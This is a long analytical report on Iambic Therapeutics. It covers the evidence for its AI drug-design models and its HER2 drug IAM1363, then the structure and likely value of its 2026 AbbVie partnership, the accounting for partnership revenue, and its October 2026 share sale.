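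Physically realistic predictions are still useful, because a chemist who starts from a mirror image of the small molecule could waste weeks. NeuralPLexer3 got the molecule's handedness right 98.8 percent of the time. In *PoseX*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025) found that most comparable AI models had trouble with handedness, which supports Iambic's decision to work on it.

Scores also depend heavily on which structures the testers choose. NeuralPLexer3's accuracy fell from 80 to 61 percent on 572 examples with an unfamiliar binding site or molecule. Iambic itself published the 61 percent figure, which is the better guide for a programme against a protein that nobody has managed to block. AlphaFold 3 had a similar drop, to about 60 percent, when Jiang and colleagues tested it on structures published since 2022.

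*PoseX* compared 23 methods and is the kind of independent test that Iambic's models need. However, it included the original NeuralPLexer, which Iambic has replaced twice. Jiang and colleagues also criticise the usual way of testing, in which software fits a molecule back into a protein structure already shaped around that molecule. Chemists designing a new drug do not have such a structure. The criticism applies less to NeuralPLexer3, which predicts the protein's shape from its sequence.

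None of the benchmarks for Enchant or NeuralPLexer measures whether hitting the target helps patients.

### IAM1363 in patients

Only one drug from Iambic's platform, IAM1363, has produced results in patients. Its reported properties match what its designers wanted. Iambic (2025) says it is more than 5,000-fold selective for HER2 over EGFR and enters the brain and spinal cord ten times as well as approved drugs of its type. These figures are good evidence that Iambic can design a molecule with several difficult properties at once.

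The phase 1 trial has four parts, according to the National Cancer Institute's *A Phase 1/1b Study of IAM1363 in HER2 Cancers*. Doctors first raise the dose in steps to find the highest that patients can tolerate. They then compare doses, treat groups of patients with particular tumours, and finally test the drug together with other cancer treatments. Iambic (2025) announced in June that it had finished the first part and begun the second. The UK Health Research Authority's *A Phase 1/1b Study of IAM1363 in Participants with Advanced Cancers* gives a planned total of about 243 patients.

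Iambic (2025) presented the first results in October 2025 at ESMO, Europe's main cancer congress. Of 18 patients who took at least 960 milligrams a day and had measurable tumours outside the brain, five (28 percent) had a partial response, which generally means that the tumours shrank by at least 30 percent in total diameter. One of three patients with measurable tumours in the brain also responded.

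These patients had already received many treatments, and some of those who responded had previously taken two of the best HER2 drugs. Tumours like theirs rarely shrink on their own, so the responses are good evidence that IAM1363 has some effect, but there are too few patients to estimate precisely how often it works. With five responses in 18 patients, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 53 percent. With one response in three patients, the range is from about 1 to 91 percent.

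Iambic described IAM1363 as safe and well tolerated but gave no side-effect rates in its announcement. This is a serious gap because drugs that block EGFR often cause diarrhoea and rashes, which IAM1363 is meant to avoid. Diarrhoea was the most common side effect of sevabertinib, a rival pill, in a trial of 209 lung cancer patients, according to MD Anderson's *ESMO 2025*. The diarrhoea rate for IAM1363 would help show whether its selectivity makes a difference to patients.

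In December 2025 Iambic told investors to expect more trial results soon. Nine months later, Miller cited "early clinical data" in support of the AbbVie deal, and Patsnap's account of the deal still referred to the ESMO presentation.

### A rival drug with the same aim

Boehringer Ingelheim's zongertinib also blocks HER2 while largely sparing EGFR, and US regulators approved it for some lung cancers in August 2025. Springer Medicine reported that it shrank tumours in 71 percent of 75 previously treated patients. Boehringer does not present it as an AI-designed drug, so chemists evidently did not need Iambic's platform to make a drug with this selectivity.

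The response rates are not directly comparable because zongertinib's patients all had lung cancer with mutations in a particular part of HER2, whereas Iambic treated patients with several cancers, including some whose HER2 had no mutation. A somewhat closer comparison is zongertinib's 48 percent response rate among lung cancer patients who had already taken an antibody-based HER2 drug, as reported by ILCN, a lung cancer news service. That rate is within the plausible range for IAM1363.

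Iambic says IAM1363 worked better than zongertinib in laboratory models of lung cancer. IAM1363 may also be more useful against tumours in the brain. Larger groups of patients in the later parts of the trial should give a better idea of both, but the trial is not due to end until March 2028, according to Mount Sinai's *A Phase 1/1b Study of IAM1363 in HER2 Cancers*.

### Two years to the first patient

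Iambic took about two years to take IAM1363 from the start of the programme to a clinical trial, compared with the usual four to seven. This is the best evidence that the platform makes drug discovery more efficient. It is stronger evidence than any benchmark because it covers the whole process.

However, HER2 was a favourable target to start with, because chemists have studied it for decades and already had several approved drugs and detailed structures to learn from. Companies also decide for themselves when a programme "started". The first drug to reach patients is likely to be one of a company's fastest, so its timetable may not be typical.

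Iambic's next two drugs have taken longer to reach trials than it seems to have expected. In November 2025 Iambic said it expected its KIF18A and CDK2/4 programmes to enter trials "in the near term", but both were still in preclinical development in September 2026. Iambic has not published when the programmes began, so they may still have been quick by industry standards. A small company may also hold back a good molecule because it lacks money.

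Enchant can have had little part in designing IAM1363, unless Iambic used a prototype. The first version of Enchant finished training in early 2024, and Iambic (2024) announced the first IAM1363 patient in March of that year. By then the molecule must have been through months of safety studies. NeuralPLexer and the automated laboratory are more likely to have helped design it.

That weakens IAM1363 as evidence for the AbbVie deal, since Enchant is the model the companies named. The CDK2/4 drug's results in people should be a better test of Enchant, because Iambic has used the model to predict how strongly molecules block CDK4.

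### Why one trial cannot show better odds

Everyone in the IAM1363 trial gets the drug, so doctors cannot tell whether patients live longer than they would have on another treatment. They can still learn from response rates, which the third part of the trial will assess with a standard method called a Simon two-stage design. Suppose a 10 percent response rate would be disappointing and 30 percent promising. In a typical version, doctors treat 15 patients and stop if no more than one responds. Otherwise they treat 10 more, and they consider the drug promising if at least six of the 25 respond. These numbers are an example and not Iambic's own.

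A trial with a control group would show whether IAM1363 is a good drug, but not whether AI improved the odds of finding one, since drug discovery sometimes produces excellent drugs and sometimes bad ones with or without AI. Measuring AI's effect would require comparing Iambic's molecules with those that equally good chemists would have made without its models.

If 10 percent of ordinary candidates win approval and AI raises that to 20 percent, a company would need to take about 85 candidates through trials to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual threshold for statistical significance. Iambic has named three drugs. It could reasonably reply that no young company can test that many, and that partners have to decide on less evidence. If so, AbbVie is relying on the platform's predictions and speed rather than on a record of success in trials.

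### Other AI-designed drugs

*How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) gives a larger sample by combining many companies' results from trials completed by the end of 2023. In phase 1, 21 of 24 AI-discovered drugs (88 percent) succeeded, compared with about 40 to 65 percent historically. In phase 2, only four of ten succeeded, which is close to the usual rate.

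This is roughly the pattern to expect if AI improves the properties that matter most in phase 1, such as safety, but not the choice of target. The benefit could still be large. If the phase 1 success rate rose from 50 to 88 percent and later rates stayed the same, the overall chance of approval would rise from 10 to almost 18 percent.

The sample is small, though, and "AI-discovered" covers everything from new molecules to old drugs with a new use. AI companies may also have chosen easier targets. The count is almost three years old, so it leaves out most of the recent trials, including some important ones.

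Insilico Medicine's rentosertib was one of the successes of 2025. Insilico used AI both to choose the target, an enzyme called TNIK, and to design the molecule. In a phase 2a trial of 71 people with idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs, patients on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity over 12 weeks, while those on placebo lost an average of 20. The trial had a control group, so it is stronger evidence than Iambic has for IAM1363, but the highest-dose and placebo groups each had fewer than 20 patients.

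Recursion dropped its drug REC-994 in the same year. The company had used AI to match an existing compound to cerebral cavernous malformation, a disease of blood vessels in the brain. Early brain scans looked encouraging, but longer treatment did not confirm the benefit. Recursion had not designed a new molecule, so Iambic can fairly say that this failure has little bearing on Enchant. The failure still shows that an AI-led programme can produce a drug that patients tolerate but that does not work.

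### From cancer to immunology and neuroscience

Early results are relatively easy to show in cancer. Doctors can use a HER2 test to identify patients whose tumours are likely to depend on the target, and a scan to see within weeks whether the tumours are shrinking. Early results are often harder to show for the diseases AbbVie wants to treat in its other two fields.

Much of Iambic's experience should carry over to immunology, where several important targets for pills, including JAK1 and TYK2, are kinases like HER2 and CDK4. Enchant's kinase scores are therefore relevant, as is the skill of blocking one kinase while sparing its relatives. A good precedent is zasocitinib, a TYK2 drug that Nimbus designed with Schrödinger's physics-based software and some machine learning. Its current owner, Takeda, reported success in two phase 3 psoriasis trials in December 2025. This suggests that computer-aided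 design can produce the kind of drug AbbVie wants, though it isn't evidence for Iambic's models.

Long-term safety is harder to infer from cancer trials. A short trial in people with advanced cancer cannot reveal side effects that take years to appear, and such effects matter much more for a pill that patients take for decades.

The evidence is weakest in neuroscience. Iambic has shown that it can design a molecule to enter the brain, and Enchant did well at predicting how strongly cells pump molecules back out. Both abilities are relevant to any brain disease. But the response in one patient's brain tumour adds little, because tumours often make the blood-brain barrier leaky, and a drug for depression or schizophrenia would have to cross an intact barrier.

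A drug that reaches the brain can also still fail in trials. AbbVie bought Cerevel for $8.7 billion, largely to obtain emraclidine, a pill for schizophrenia, but announced in November 2024 that the drug had failed to beat a placebo in two phase 2 trials. Patients given a placebo in psychiatric trials often improve considerably, and scientists still don't understand well what causes these illnesses. More accurate predictions of solubility, clearance or brain entry would not solve either problem.

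## How the upfront payment, milestones and royalties work

Besides the undisclosed upfront payment, Iambic can earn success-based milestone payments and tiered royalties on net sales, according to pharmaphorum, which gives no royalty rates or sales thresholds. Exact figures are most likely to appear in the S-1 or in later filings, such as the final prospectus and the first quarterly report.

### The upfront payment

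An upfront payment is usually due within a few weeks of the contract taking effect. Iambic would normally keep it even if every programme fails, so AbbVie bears all the risk on this payment.

Buyers pay the most upfront when a drug already exists. In July 2025 AbbVie licensed ISB 2001, an experimental drug for cancer and autoimmune disease, from IGI Therapeutics for $700 million upfront and up to $1.225 billion in milestones, according to Covington (2025), the law firm that represented IGI. The upfront payment was 36 percent of the most AbbVie could pay before royalties. AbbVie could examine ISB 2001, whereas most of the molecules it wants Iambic to find probably don't exist yet, so the upfront share in the Iambic deal is likely to be much lower.

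The size of an upfront payment gives some indication of the buyer's confidence, because the buyer cannot get the money back. It also depends on what each side needs. A small company that is short of cash may accept lower royalties in return for more money now, while one that has just raised $150 million has less need to do so.

### Milestone payments

A programme triggers a milestone payment when it reaches a point named in the contract, and the payment is often due 30 to 60 days later. Typical triggers are the selection of a drug candidate, the first dose in a human, the start of phase 2 and phase 3, approval, and a level of annual sales. Approval often triggers several payments, for example one each for the United States, Europe and Japan. A sales milestone is usually paid once, after the first year in which sales pass the threshold.

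Some milestones are much easier to verify than others. The companies can easily confirm that a first patient has taken a drug, but a molecule becomes a drug candidate when a committee decides it is good enough, and the two companies have different interests in that decision. Iambic would be paid if the committee approved the molecule, and AbbVie would then have to pay for safety studies and trials. AbbVie would therefore want its own scientists to have the final say, or at least a precise list of properties the molecule must have.

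If a programme fails, Iambic does not receive the payments it hoped for and bears any research costs that AbbVie did not cover. AbbVie loses whatever it has spent on the programme, which can be hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of phase 3. Iambic also depends on AbbVie's decisions, because the larger partner in such a deal can usually end a programme after giving notice. A general promise to make reasonable efforts rarely obliges that partner to continue with a drug it no longer wants.

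Much of the money in a drug deal can depend on late events, as it did in AbbVie's deal with I-Mab for the cancer antibody lemzoparlimab. Drug Discovery News' *AbbVie and I-Mab collaborate on lemzoparlimab* gives the terms as $180 million upfront, $20 million for phase 1 results and up to $1.74 billion in further milestones. Of those further milestones, $840 million depended on clinical development and approval and $900 million on commercial success, so I-Mab could have taken the drug to approval and still received just over half of the total. AbbVie ended the agreement in 2023, and I-Mab never received most of the money.

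By early December 2026 the Iambic agreement was eleven weeks old, almost certainly too soon for a payment tied to a new drug candidate, since EvolveImmune took a year and a half to earn one from AbbVie. Some contracts include small early payments, such as for agreeing on a target, but companies often don't announce them.

### Tiered royalties

Royalties begin when AbbVie sells a drug, and companies usually pay them every quarter. The tiers normally work like income tax bands, so a higher rate applies only to the sales above each threshold. This table applies invented rates to a drug with net sales of $1.4 billion in one year.

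| Part of annual net sales | Royalty rate | Royalty |
|---|---|---|
| First $500 million | 5% | $25 million |
| Next $500 million | 8% | $40 million |
| Remaining $400 million | 11% | $44 million |
| All $1.4 billion | 7.8% on average | $109 million |

If the top rate applied to all sales, Iambic would receive $154 million. A press release that describes royalties as "up to" a certain percentage can therefore lead readers to overestimate what the smaller company will earn. The sales count usually resets to zero each year.

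Net sales are sales minus rebates, discounts and returns, which can amount to a large part of a drug's list price in the United States. Government price negotiations can reduce net sales further. AbbVie expected lower negotiated prices for Imbruvica, one of its small-molecule cancer drugs, to reduce its revenue in 2026, according to an automated summary of its results by the software company VectorShift. If the same happened to a drug Iambic had helped to design, Iambic's royalties would also fall, although it would have no control over the price.

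Royalties typically last until the main patents expire or until about ten years after the first sale in a country, whichever is later. Many contracts also cut the rate if cheap copies appear or if the seller has to pay someone else for a patent.

Unlike milestones, royalties have no upper limit, so a very successful drug can make them worth more than everything else in the contract. AbbVie's Rinvoq had sales of $2.706 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to SmartArena's *AbbVie v treťom štvrťroku 2026 zvýšila tržby o 10,3 %* (2026). A full year at that pace, which very few drugs ever reach, would produce a royalty of more than $1.1 billion at the invented rates.

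### What a $400 million headline could be worth

The headline value of a deal is the largest total it could pay. To estimate what it is really worth, an analyst multiplies each milestone by the chance of reaching it and then reduces the result for the delay:

value today = payment × chance ÷ (1 + discount rate)^years

The discount rate accounts for money being worth less the later it arrives. At 10 percent, a dollar due in 15 years is worth about 24 cents today. The following programme is invented, and none of its figures come from the AbbVie contract. Each probability is measured from the start of the programme.

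| Milestone | Payment | Chance | Expected payment | Year | Value today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate selection | $5m | 50% | $2.5m | 2 | $2.07m |
| First human dose | $10m | 35% | $3.5m | 3 | $2.63m |
| Phase 2 | $25m | 20% | $5.0m | 5 | $3.10m |
| Phase 3 | $60m | 7% | $4.2m | 7 | $2.16m |
| Approval | $100m | 4% | $4.0m | 11 | $1.40m |
| Sales target | $200m | 2% | $4.0m | 15 | $0.96m |
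| **Total** | **$400m** | | **$23.2m** | | **$12.32m** |

The programme's milestone payments have an expected value of $23.2 million, or 5.8 percent of the $400 million headline figure. After discounting, they are worth about $12.3 million today, or 3.1 percent of the headline figure. A small biotech company might reasonably use a higher discount rate, since its investors demand a higher return. At a discount rate of 15 percent, the value falls to about $9.6 million.

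The sales milestone makes up half of the headline figure but 8 percent of the value today, while 63 percent of that value comes from the first three milestones, which are a tenth of the headline figure. Negotiators can therefore add a large sales milestone to make a deal sound much bigger at little expected cost to the buyer. Adding another $200 million on the same terms would raise this headline figure by half, to $600 million, but increase the value today by less than $1 million.

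The expected value is also an average, and the programme would never pay that exact amount. It has a 50 percent chance of paying nothing, an 80 percent chance of paying $15 million or less, and a 2 percent chance of paying the full $400 million. Having several programmes would make Iambic's income depend less on luck, but even with ten like this one, the chance of at least one approval would be only about a third.

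The example leaves out royalties, as headline values normally do. Suppose the drug, if approved, sells an average of $1 billion a year for ten years, starting in year 12. The invented royalty rates would give Iambic $65 million a year. With a 4 percent chance of approval, the expected royalties total $26 million, slightly more than all the expected milestones. Because they would arrive so late, they are worth only about $5.6 million today.

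On these assumptions, a $50 million upfront payment would be worth about as much as the milestones from four such programmes, which would have a combined headline value of $1.6 billion. If AbbVie's upfront payment was large, it could easily be the most valuable part of the deal for Iambic.

### How the chances compare with published rates

The table below turns the invented chances into the odds of passing each step. The published rates for the two steps before human trials are industry-wide estimates from *How to improve R&D productivity* (2010), by Paul and colleagues, most of them at the drugmaker Eli Lilly. The rest come from a study by BIO, the American biotechnology trade association, of trials between 2011 and 2020.

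| Step | Invented programme | Published rate |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the programme to drug candidate | 50% | 51% |
| Drug candidate to first human dose | 70% | 69% |
| First human dose to phase 2 | 57% | 52% |
| Phase 2 to phase 3 | 35% | 29% |
| Phase 3 to approval | 57% | 52% |

The invented programme's assumed success rates are close to the published rates before human trials and somewhat optimistic afterwards. These small differences compound to give it a 4 percent chance of approval from the start, compared with about 2.8 percent at the published rates. At the published rates, if half of approved drugs still reach the sales target, the expected milestone payments fall to about $19.4 million and their value today falls to about $10.9 million.

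The odds also vary between AbbVie's three fields. In BIO's data, a drug entering phase 1 had a 10.7 percent chance of approval in autoimmune disease, 5.9 percent in neurology and 5.3 percent in cancer. The same milestones would therefore be worth more to Iambic for an immunology programme than for a neuroscience or cancer one.

Iambic would argue that its technology improves these odds. If its drugs passed phase 1 at the 88 percent rate that Jayatunga and colleagues found for AI-discovered drugs, and success rates at later stages stayed the same, the expected milestone payments would rise from $23.2 million to about $32.5 million. That is still only 8 percent of the headline figure.

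The actual payments could also be larger than the invented ones, particularly early on. AbbVie paid EvolveImmune $18 million for a drug candidate, more than three times the $5 million in the example. Using $18 million instead would add $6.5 million to the expected value, much more than the extra $200 million sales milestone would.

### Other AbbVie deals

AbbVie's deal with Neomorph is probably the closest published comparison. Neomorph, like Iambic, is a San Diego company that discovers small molecules. Its "molecular glues" make a cell destroy a disease-causing protein. The deal covers several targets in oncology and immunology. Neomorph receives an upfront payment of undisclosed size and could earn up to $1.64 billion in option fees and milestones, plus tiered royalties (AbbVie, 2025).

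An option lets the buyer wait for early results before deciding whether to license a drug, for a fee if it goes ahead. Press accounts of the Iambic deal do not mention options, so the Neomorph and Iambic contracts may divide the risk differently. If the Neomorph deal covered four targets, its $1.64 billion would come to $410 million per target, about the same as the invented programme. If the payments also had the same timing and odds, they would be worth about $50 million today.

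AbbVie's deal with Disco has a higher headline value, $2.5 billion according to Gibney, but it covers antibodies rather than small molecules. A larger total may simply reflect more programmes or larger sales milestones.

Both deals show that AbbVie is willing to agree to a headline value of more than $1 billion for early research. Iambic could also earn over $1.7 billion from its deal with Takeda. A similar figure for Iambic's collaboration with AbbVie would therefore be unremarkable, and on its own would be little evidence of how much AbbVie expects to pay.

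### What AbbVie's accounts reveal about the upfront payment

AbbVie reports a quarterly charge called "acquired IPR&D and milestones", which includes upfront payments. IPR&D (in-process research and development) means experimental drugs and related rights that AbbVie buys from others. According to VectorShift, the charge in the third quarter of 2025 came mainly from the purchase of the company Capstan and from the IGI licence.

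AbbVie and Iambic announced their deal nine days before the end of the third quarter of 2026, so that quarter's charge may include the upfront payment. SmartArena reports that such charges had reduced AbbVie's earnings by $0.69 a share so far in 2026. AbbVie (2026) put the first-quarter effect at $0.41, which leaves $0.28 for the second and third quarters together.

At $0.28 a share, the total is about $500 million. *AbbVie Q3 Income Advances* (dpa-AFX, 2026) reports third-quarter profit of $4.218 billion, or $2.37 a share, which implies about 1.78 billion shares. The previous year's results support this conversion. AbbVie (2025) reported revenue of $15.776 billion for the third quarter of 2025, and the charge was 17 percent of that, or about $2.68 billion. AbbVie gave the charge's effect as $1.50 a share, which implies about 1.79 billion shares.

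The Iambic payment was therefore probably no more than about $500 million, if AbbVie recorded all of it by the end of September. If AbbVie could deduct the whole amount at the US federal tax rate of 21 percent, the limit would be about $630 million. Either figure also includes every other deal in the same six months, so the true limit is lower.

This limit may not hold, because the charge may not include the whole payment. AbbVie would have recorded the payment later if the contract took effect after September. It might also have treated part of the money as payment for software or future research, and spread that part over several years as an ordinary research cost. AbbVie's $11 billion deal for Apogee, for example, equals about $6 a share, so most of it cannot be in the $0.69. AbbVie either had not completed that purchase by the end of September or recorded most of it elsewhere.

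The $500 million limit is too high to be informative. It is more than all the private money Iambic had raised. It is also more than half of the valuation of just over $800 million that Iambic sought in October, according to pharmaphorum's *Iambic prices its IPO, seeking to raise up to $160m* (2026). Few people would have expected an upfront payment near that size. AbbVie's accounts would be consistent with a payment of either $10 million or $100 million, a difference that would matter greatly to Iambic.

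### Why the companies may have kept the amounts private

There are good reasons not to disclose the upfront payment that have nothing to do with the size of the deal. AbbVie had revenue of $17.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $190 million a day. An upfront payment of $50 million would be about six hours' revenue, too little for AbbVie's investors to care about. Disclosing the payment would also help the next small company that negotiates with AbbVie and show Iambic's other potential partners what AbbVie had paid.

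The share sale is another innocent explanation for leaving the figures out of the press release. US law restricts how a company can promote itself while it prepares to sell shares, and a billion-dollar headline on the day of the filing could have looked like an attempt to stir up demand. Lawyers often prefer to put such figures in the prospectus, next to the risks. But Miller still called Iambic a leader among its competitors in the announcement, which suggests the lawyers were not especially strict.

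A sceptic might suspect that Iambic did not publish the figures because the upfront payment was small, the deal covers only a few programmes, or the maximum total was below Takeda's and would have looked disappointing. Small companies usually like to publish large numbers, especially when they are looking for investors, and Iambic did so with Takeda only seven months earlier. If AbbVie had offered more, Iambic would have had an obvious reason to ask for permission to announce it.

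The missing upfront figure is weak evidence that the deal is modest, because AbbVie and Neomorph did not publish theirs either. The missing headline total is slightly better evidence, because AbbVie published one for Neomorph and the companies could have cheaply reached an impressive total by adding sales milestones. This makes a modest deal somewhat more likely, but the restrictions around the share sale could explain the omission just as easily. Even if AbbVie thinks highly of the technology, it might sensibly make a small upfront payment, start with a few programmes and pay more once they work, because the technology has no record of approved drugs to judge it by.

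## Partnership income in Iambic's revenue and share sale

Iambic has no approved drug to sell, so almost all its revenue has to come from partners such as AbbVie. Shareholders cover the rest of its costs. The AbbVie deal helped with both sources of money. AbbVie promised Iambic cash, and Iambic could point to a well-known customer when it sold shares to investors three weeks later.

### What Iambic supplies and what it gets back

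Iambic had announced six partnerships by the time of the share sale, and they differ greatly in how much cash they can bring in.

| Partner | Announced | What Iambic supplies | What Iambic gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lundbeck | September 2024 | Design of a migraine drug | Probably research fees and success payments |
| Revolution Medicines | 2025 | Access to NeuralPLexer | Access to Revolution's own data |
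| Jazz | 2025 | IAM1363, for a combination study | Jazz's drug for the same study |
| Takeda | February 2026 | Drug design, laboratory work and access to NeuralPLexer | Upfront, research-cost and technology-access payments, possible success payments of over $1.7 billion, and royalties |
| Bayer | June 2026 | AI-driven drug discovery | Probably research fees and success payments |
| AbbVie | September 2026 | Enchant version 3 and joint drug design | Upfront payment, possible milestone payments and tiered royalties |

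For Lundbeck and Bayer, the last column assumes the usual terms for this kind of work.

Iambic and Lundbeck are working to discover a small molecule for migraine, BioWorld reported. Their collaboration is much narrower than AbbVie's, which covers three fields, but it gave Iambic a neuroscience partner two years before AbbVie signed.

According to Iambic (2025), Revolution Medicines, a Californian cancer drug developer, provides its data in exchange for NeuralPLexer. It may also pay fees. The data could be worth more to Iambic than a fee if they improve the model for later customers, but the contract may limit how Iambic can use them.

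Iambic's agreement with Jazz covers a study of IAM1363 combined with zanidatamab, a Jazz antibody that also targets HER2. The study is in breast cancer patients who have already taken Enhertu, a leading HER2 drug. Iambic calls the deal a research collaboration and drug supply agreement. In such agreements, the partner usually provides its drug free, which saves money but brings in no revenue.

Takeda pays Iambic in more ways than Jazz or Revolution does. Its research-cost payments are fairly dependable because they help cover the work of Iambic's scientists, but Iambic spends most of the money on salaries and chemicals. The technology-access payments are more like a software subscription, letting Takeda's chemists use NeuralPLexer on projects that Iambic has no part in. This use adds little to Iambic's costs, and the income does not depend on any drug succeeding. If AbbVie's chemists use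 Enchant themselves, part of AbbVie's upfront payment may be for similar access.

Takeda was also more specific than AbbVie about what it wants. Chris Arendt, its head of research, hopes to move faster from an early project to an IND, the application to begin human trials. Iambic said the work would cover "a select set" of programmes, so the $1.7 billion in possible payments depends on several drugs.

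### How a contract turns into revenue

A company can receive a large upfront payment and report very little revenue that year. Under ASC 606, the US accounting standard for contracts with customers, a company lists what it has promised to deliver, works out how much it can count on receiving, and reports that amount as revenue as it delivers. Cash received but not yet earned is called deferred revenue, and it is a liability because the company still owes the work.

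Suppose a partner pays Iambic $30 million on signing for three years of research. Iambic measures its progress by dividing its costs so far by the total it expects to spend, which is a common method. By the end of the three years in turn it has done 20, 60 and 100 percent of the work. In the second year the project produces a drug candidate, which triggers a milestone payment of $5 million. At the end of each year:

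revenue to date = share of work done × payments secured so far

| Year | Cash received | Work done by year-end | Revenue to date | Revenue for the year | Deferred revenue at year-end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $30m | 20% | $6m | $6m | $24m |
| 2 | $5m | 60% | $21m | $15m | $14m |
| 3 | $0 | 100% | $35m | $14m | $0 |

In the second year, Iambic has secured $35 million and done 60 percent of the work, so it has earned $21 million in total. It reported $6 million of that in the first year, which leaves $15 million to report in the second. If the milestone payment is for the research as a whole, the $15 million includes only $3 million of it. Iambic reports the other $2 million in the third year, even though it has already received the cash.

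Iambic leaves the milestone payment out of its revenue calculation until the project has reached the milestone or is close to it. Accounting rules allow a company to count an uncertain payment only if the company probably won't have to reverse a significant part of that revenue later. A payment that depends on an experiment's result or a regulator's decision rarely meets this condition in advance.

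Losses can be as misleading as revenue, because a shrinking loss can make a company look healthier to investors while its cash is running down. If the whole company costs $20 million a year to run and has no other income, it reports a loss of $14 million in the first year while its cash rises by $10 million. In the third year, its loss is $6 million, but its cash falls by $20 million.

Revenue also depends on estimates of the project's total cost. If Iambic's managers decided at the end of the second year that the project would cost more than expected, they might put progress at 50 percent instead of 60. Revenue for that year would then be $11.5 million instead of $15 million, with no change in the cash received.

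Losing a partner can even increase revenue. If the partner ended the contract after the first year, Iambic would normally keep the upfront payment and owe no further work, so it would record the remaining $24 million as revenue at once. Its revenue that year would rise from $6 million to $24 million.

The timing also depends on what the partner is paying for. If the $30 million were for a licence to a finished molecule, Iambic would usually report all of it when the partner could start using the licence. If it were for access to a model that Iambic runs and keeps updating, Iambic would usually spread the revenue over the access period. Iambic will probably report most of AbbVie's payment over time, because the payment is mainly for research that Iambic has yet to do.

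Accounting rules generally require a supplier to estimate the value of noncash payment, such as Revolution's data. Depending on the contract, Iambic could therefore report some revenue that never brings in cash.

Iambic would report royalties and sales-based milestone payments in the period when AbbVie makes the drug sales that trigger them, even if the money arrived a few months later. On the usual timetable, Iambic would report no royalties from the AbbVie deal before about 2036.

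### The accounts behind the share sale

The accounts in Iambic's S-1 almost certainly end on 30 June 2026, twelve weeks before the AbbVie announcement. US rules generally require the accounts for a company's first share sale to be less than about four and a half months old. By 21 September the first-quarter accounts were too old. The third quarter had not ended when Iambic filed, and it ended only two weeks before Iambic sold the shares.

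Investors therefore bought shares on the basis of accounts that included no AbbVie revenue. A company usually describes an important contract signed after the accounting period in the text of its prospectus and in a note to the accounts, but the contract does not change the revenue, loss or cash reported for that period.

The dates of the other deals roughly indicate where earlier revenue came from. A company of Iambic's size normally provides full accounts for two years, here 2024 and 2025, and for the latest half-year. Lundbeck signed in late September 2024, so its deal could have contributed revenue for only about three months of that year but for all of 2025. Revolution also signed in 2025. The first half of 2026 would include up to five months of the Takeda contract and no more than a few weeks of Bayer's.

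Partnership revenue was therefore probably small in 2024 and higher in the first half of 2026, when Takeda was likely the largest source. Companies have to disclose when a single customer provides 10 percent or more of revenue. Iambic has so few contracts that several of its partners could reach that threshold, and losing one would reduce revenue substantially.

The reports of the offering by pharmaphorum and 24/7 Wall St. do not give Iambic's revenue, net loss or cash. Iambic had raised $462 million privately over about seven years, so unless it also borrowed, it spent at most about $66 million a year more than its partners paid it, on average. That average would be lower if it had cash left at the time of the sale. Its current spending is probably above its past average, because it now has patients in a trial and has just trained a much larger model.

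The hypothetical contract brings in $35 million over three years, or just under $12 million a year. Iambic would need almost six such contracts at once to bring in $66 million a year. Even that would not close the gap, because Iambic would have to spend much of the money on the partners' research. Partnerships of this size can make investors' money last longer but are unlikely to replace it.

Iambic's first quarterly report as a public company was due by about 30 November 2026. It covers the period to 30 September and is the first that could include the AbbVie contract. If the contract took effect on the day it was announced, the report would cover ten days of it. Over those ten days, a $30 million upfront payment spread evenly over three years would add less than $300,000 to revenue, leaving about $29.7 million in deferred revenue.

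Deferred revenue is therefore the best place in the accounts to look for AbbVie's payment. An increase between June and September would not give the exact amount, because Bayer's payment could fall in the same period and Iambic would also have recognized some of Takeda's payment as revenue. Any note on new contracts would help separate the payments. The annual accounts, due by the end of March 2027, will cover more than three months of work with AbbVie.

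### The October share sale

Iambic sold 9,375,000 shares at $16 each on 14 October and raised $150 million before fees, as 24/7 Wall St.'s *Iambic Therapeutics (IAM) prices IPO at $16, raising $150 million on Nasdaq* (2026) reported. Trading began the next day. The price was in the middle of Iambic's proposed range of $15 to $17.

Nexithon Technologies' *Iambic's $150M IPO Tests the Promise of AI-Designed Cancer Drugs* (2026) valued Iambic at about $758 million. That implies 47.4 million shares, so the new investors bought about a fifth of the company. Before the sale, pharmaphorum reported a value of more than $800 million, which is consistent with the same number of shares at the top price of $17.

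Two existing backers had indicated that they might buy about $60 million of shares, which would leave only $90 million for all other investors. They were ARK Investment Management, a fund manager that specialises in new technology, and Duquesne Family Office, which manages the fortune of the investor Stanley Druckenmiller. Their interest is partly a good sign, because they already knew the company, but they also had a stake that a failed sale would have hurt.

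The choice of banks, which included J.P. Morgan and Citigroup, is weak evidence of strong demand from large investors, although 24/7 Wall St. saw it as a sign of such demand. Banks earn fees for selling shares, and Iambic set its price no higher than the middle of the range.

The sale price valued Iambic at about $608 million, excluding the $150 million of new money. That was 9 percent less than the April 2026 valuation of $671 million given in *Iambic Therapeutics IPO*, a page from Forge, a marketplace for shares in private companies. Between April and the sale, Iambic signed deals with Bayer and AbbVie and launched Enchant version 3.

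The comparison makes it hard to argue that the AbbVie deal greatly increased what investors were willing to pay in the sale itself. Investors may still have valued the deal, and the price might have been even lower without it. Private valuations tend to be too high, because they often price every share like the newest ones, which carry extra protection if the company does badly. The two figures may also count employees' share options differently.

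### Where the money goes

Iambic plans to spend most of the proceeds on its own drugs:

| Use | Amount | Share of the planned spending |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-stage trials of IAM1363 | $75m | 60% |
| Early trials of IAM217 | $15m | 12% |
| Early trials of IAM-C1 | $15m | 12% |
| The AI platform | $20m | 16% |
| Total | $125m | 100% |

Of the $150 million, $25 million remains. Banks usually keep about 7 percent of a share sale this size, which would be $10.5 million here, and Iambic also has to pay lawyers and accountants. That would leave perhaps $10 million for everything else.

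Iambic plans to spend almost four times as much on IAM1363 alone, which predates the first finished version of Enchant, as on the platform. This suggests that the offering is more a bet on that molecule than on the technology, although Nexithon Technologies, an investment firm, describes it as "less a wager on one molecule" than on the technology that produces the molecules. A disappointing trial of IAM1363 would damage the share price even if AbbVie's chemists had good results with Enchant.

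The plan sets aside no separate sum for the AbbVie collaboration. AbbVie's upfront payment presumably covers at least part of the work, and the $20 million for the platform would help all the partners. New shareholders get a share of whatever AbbVie pays later, without paying for AbbVie's trials.

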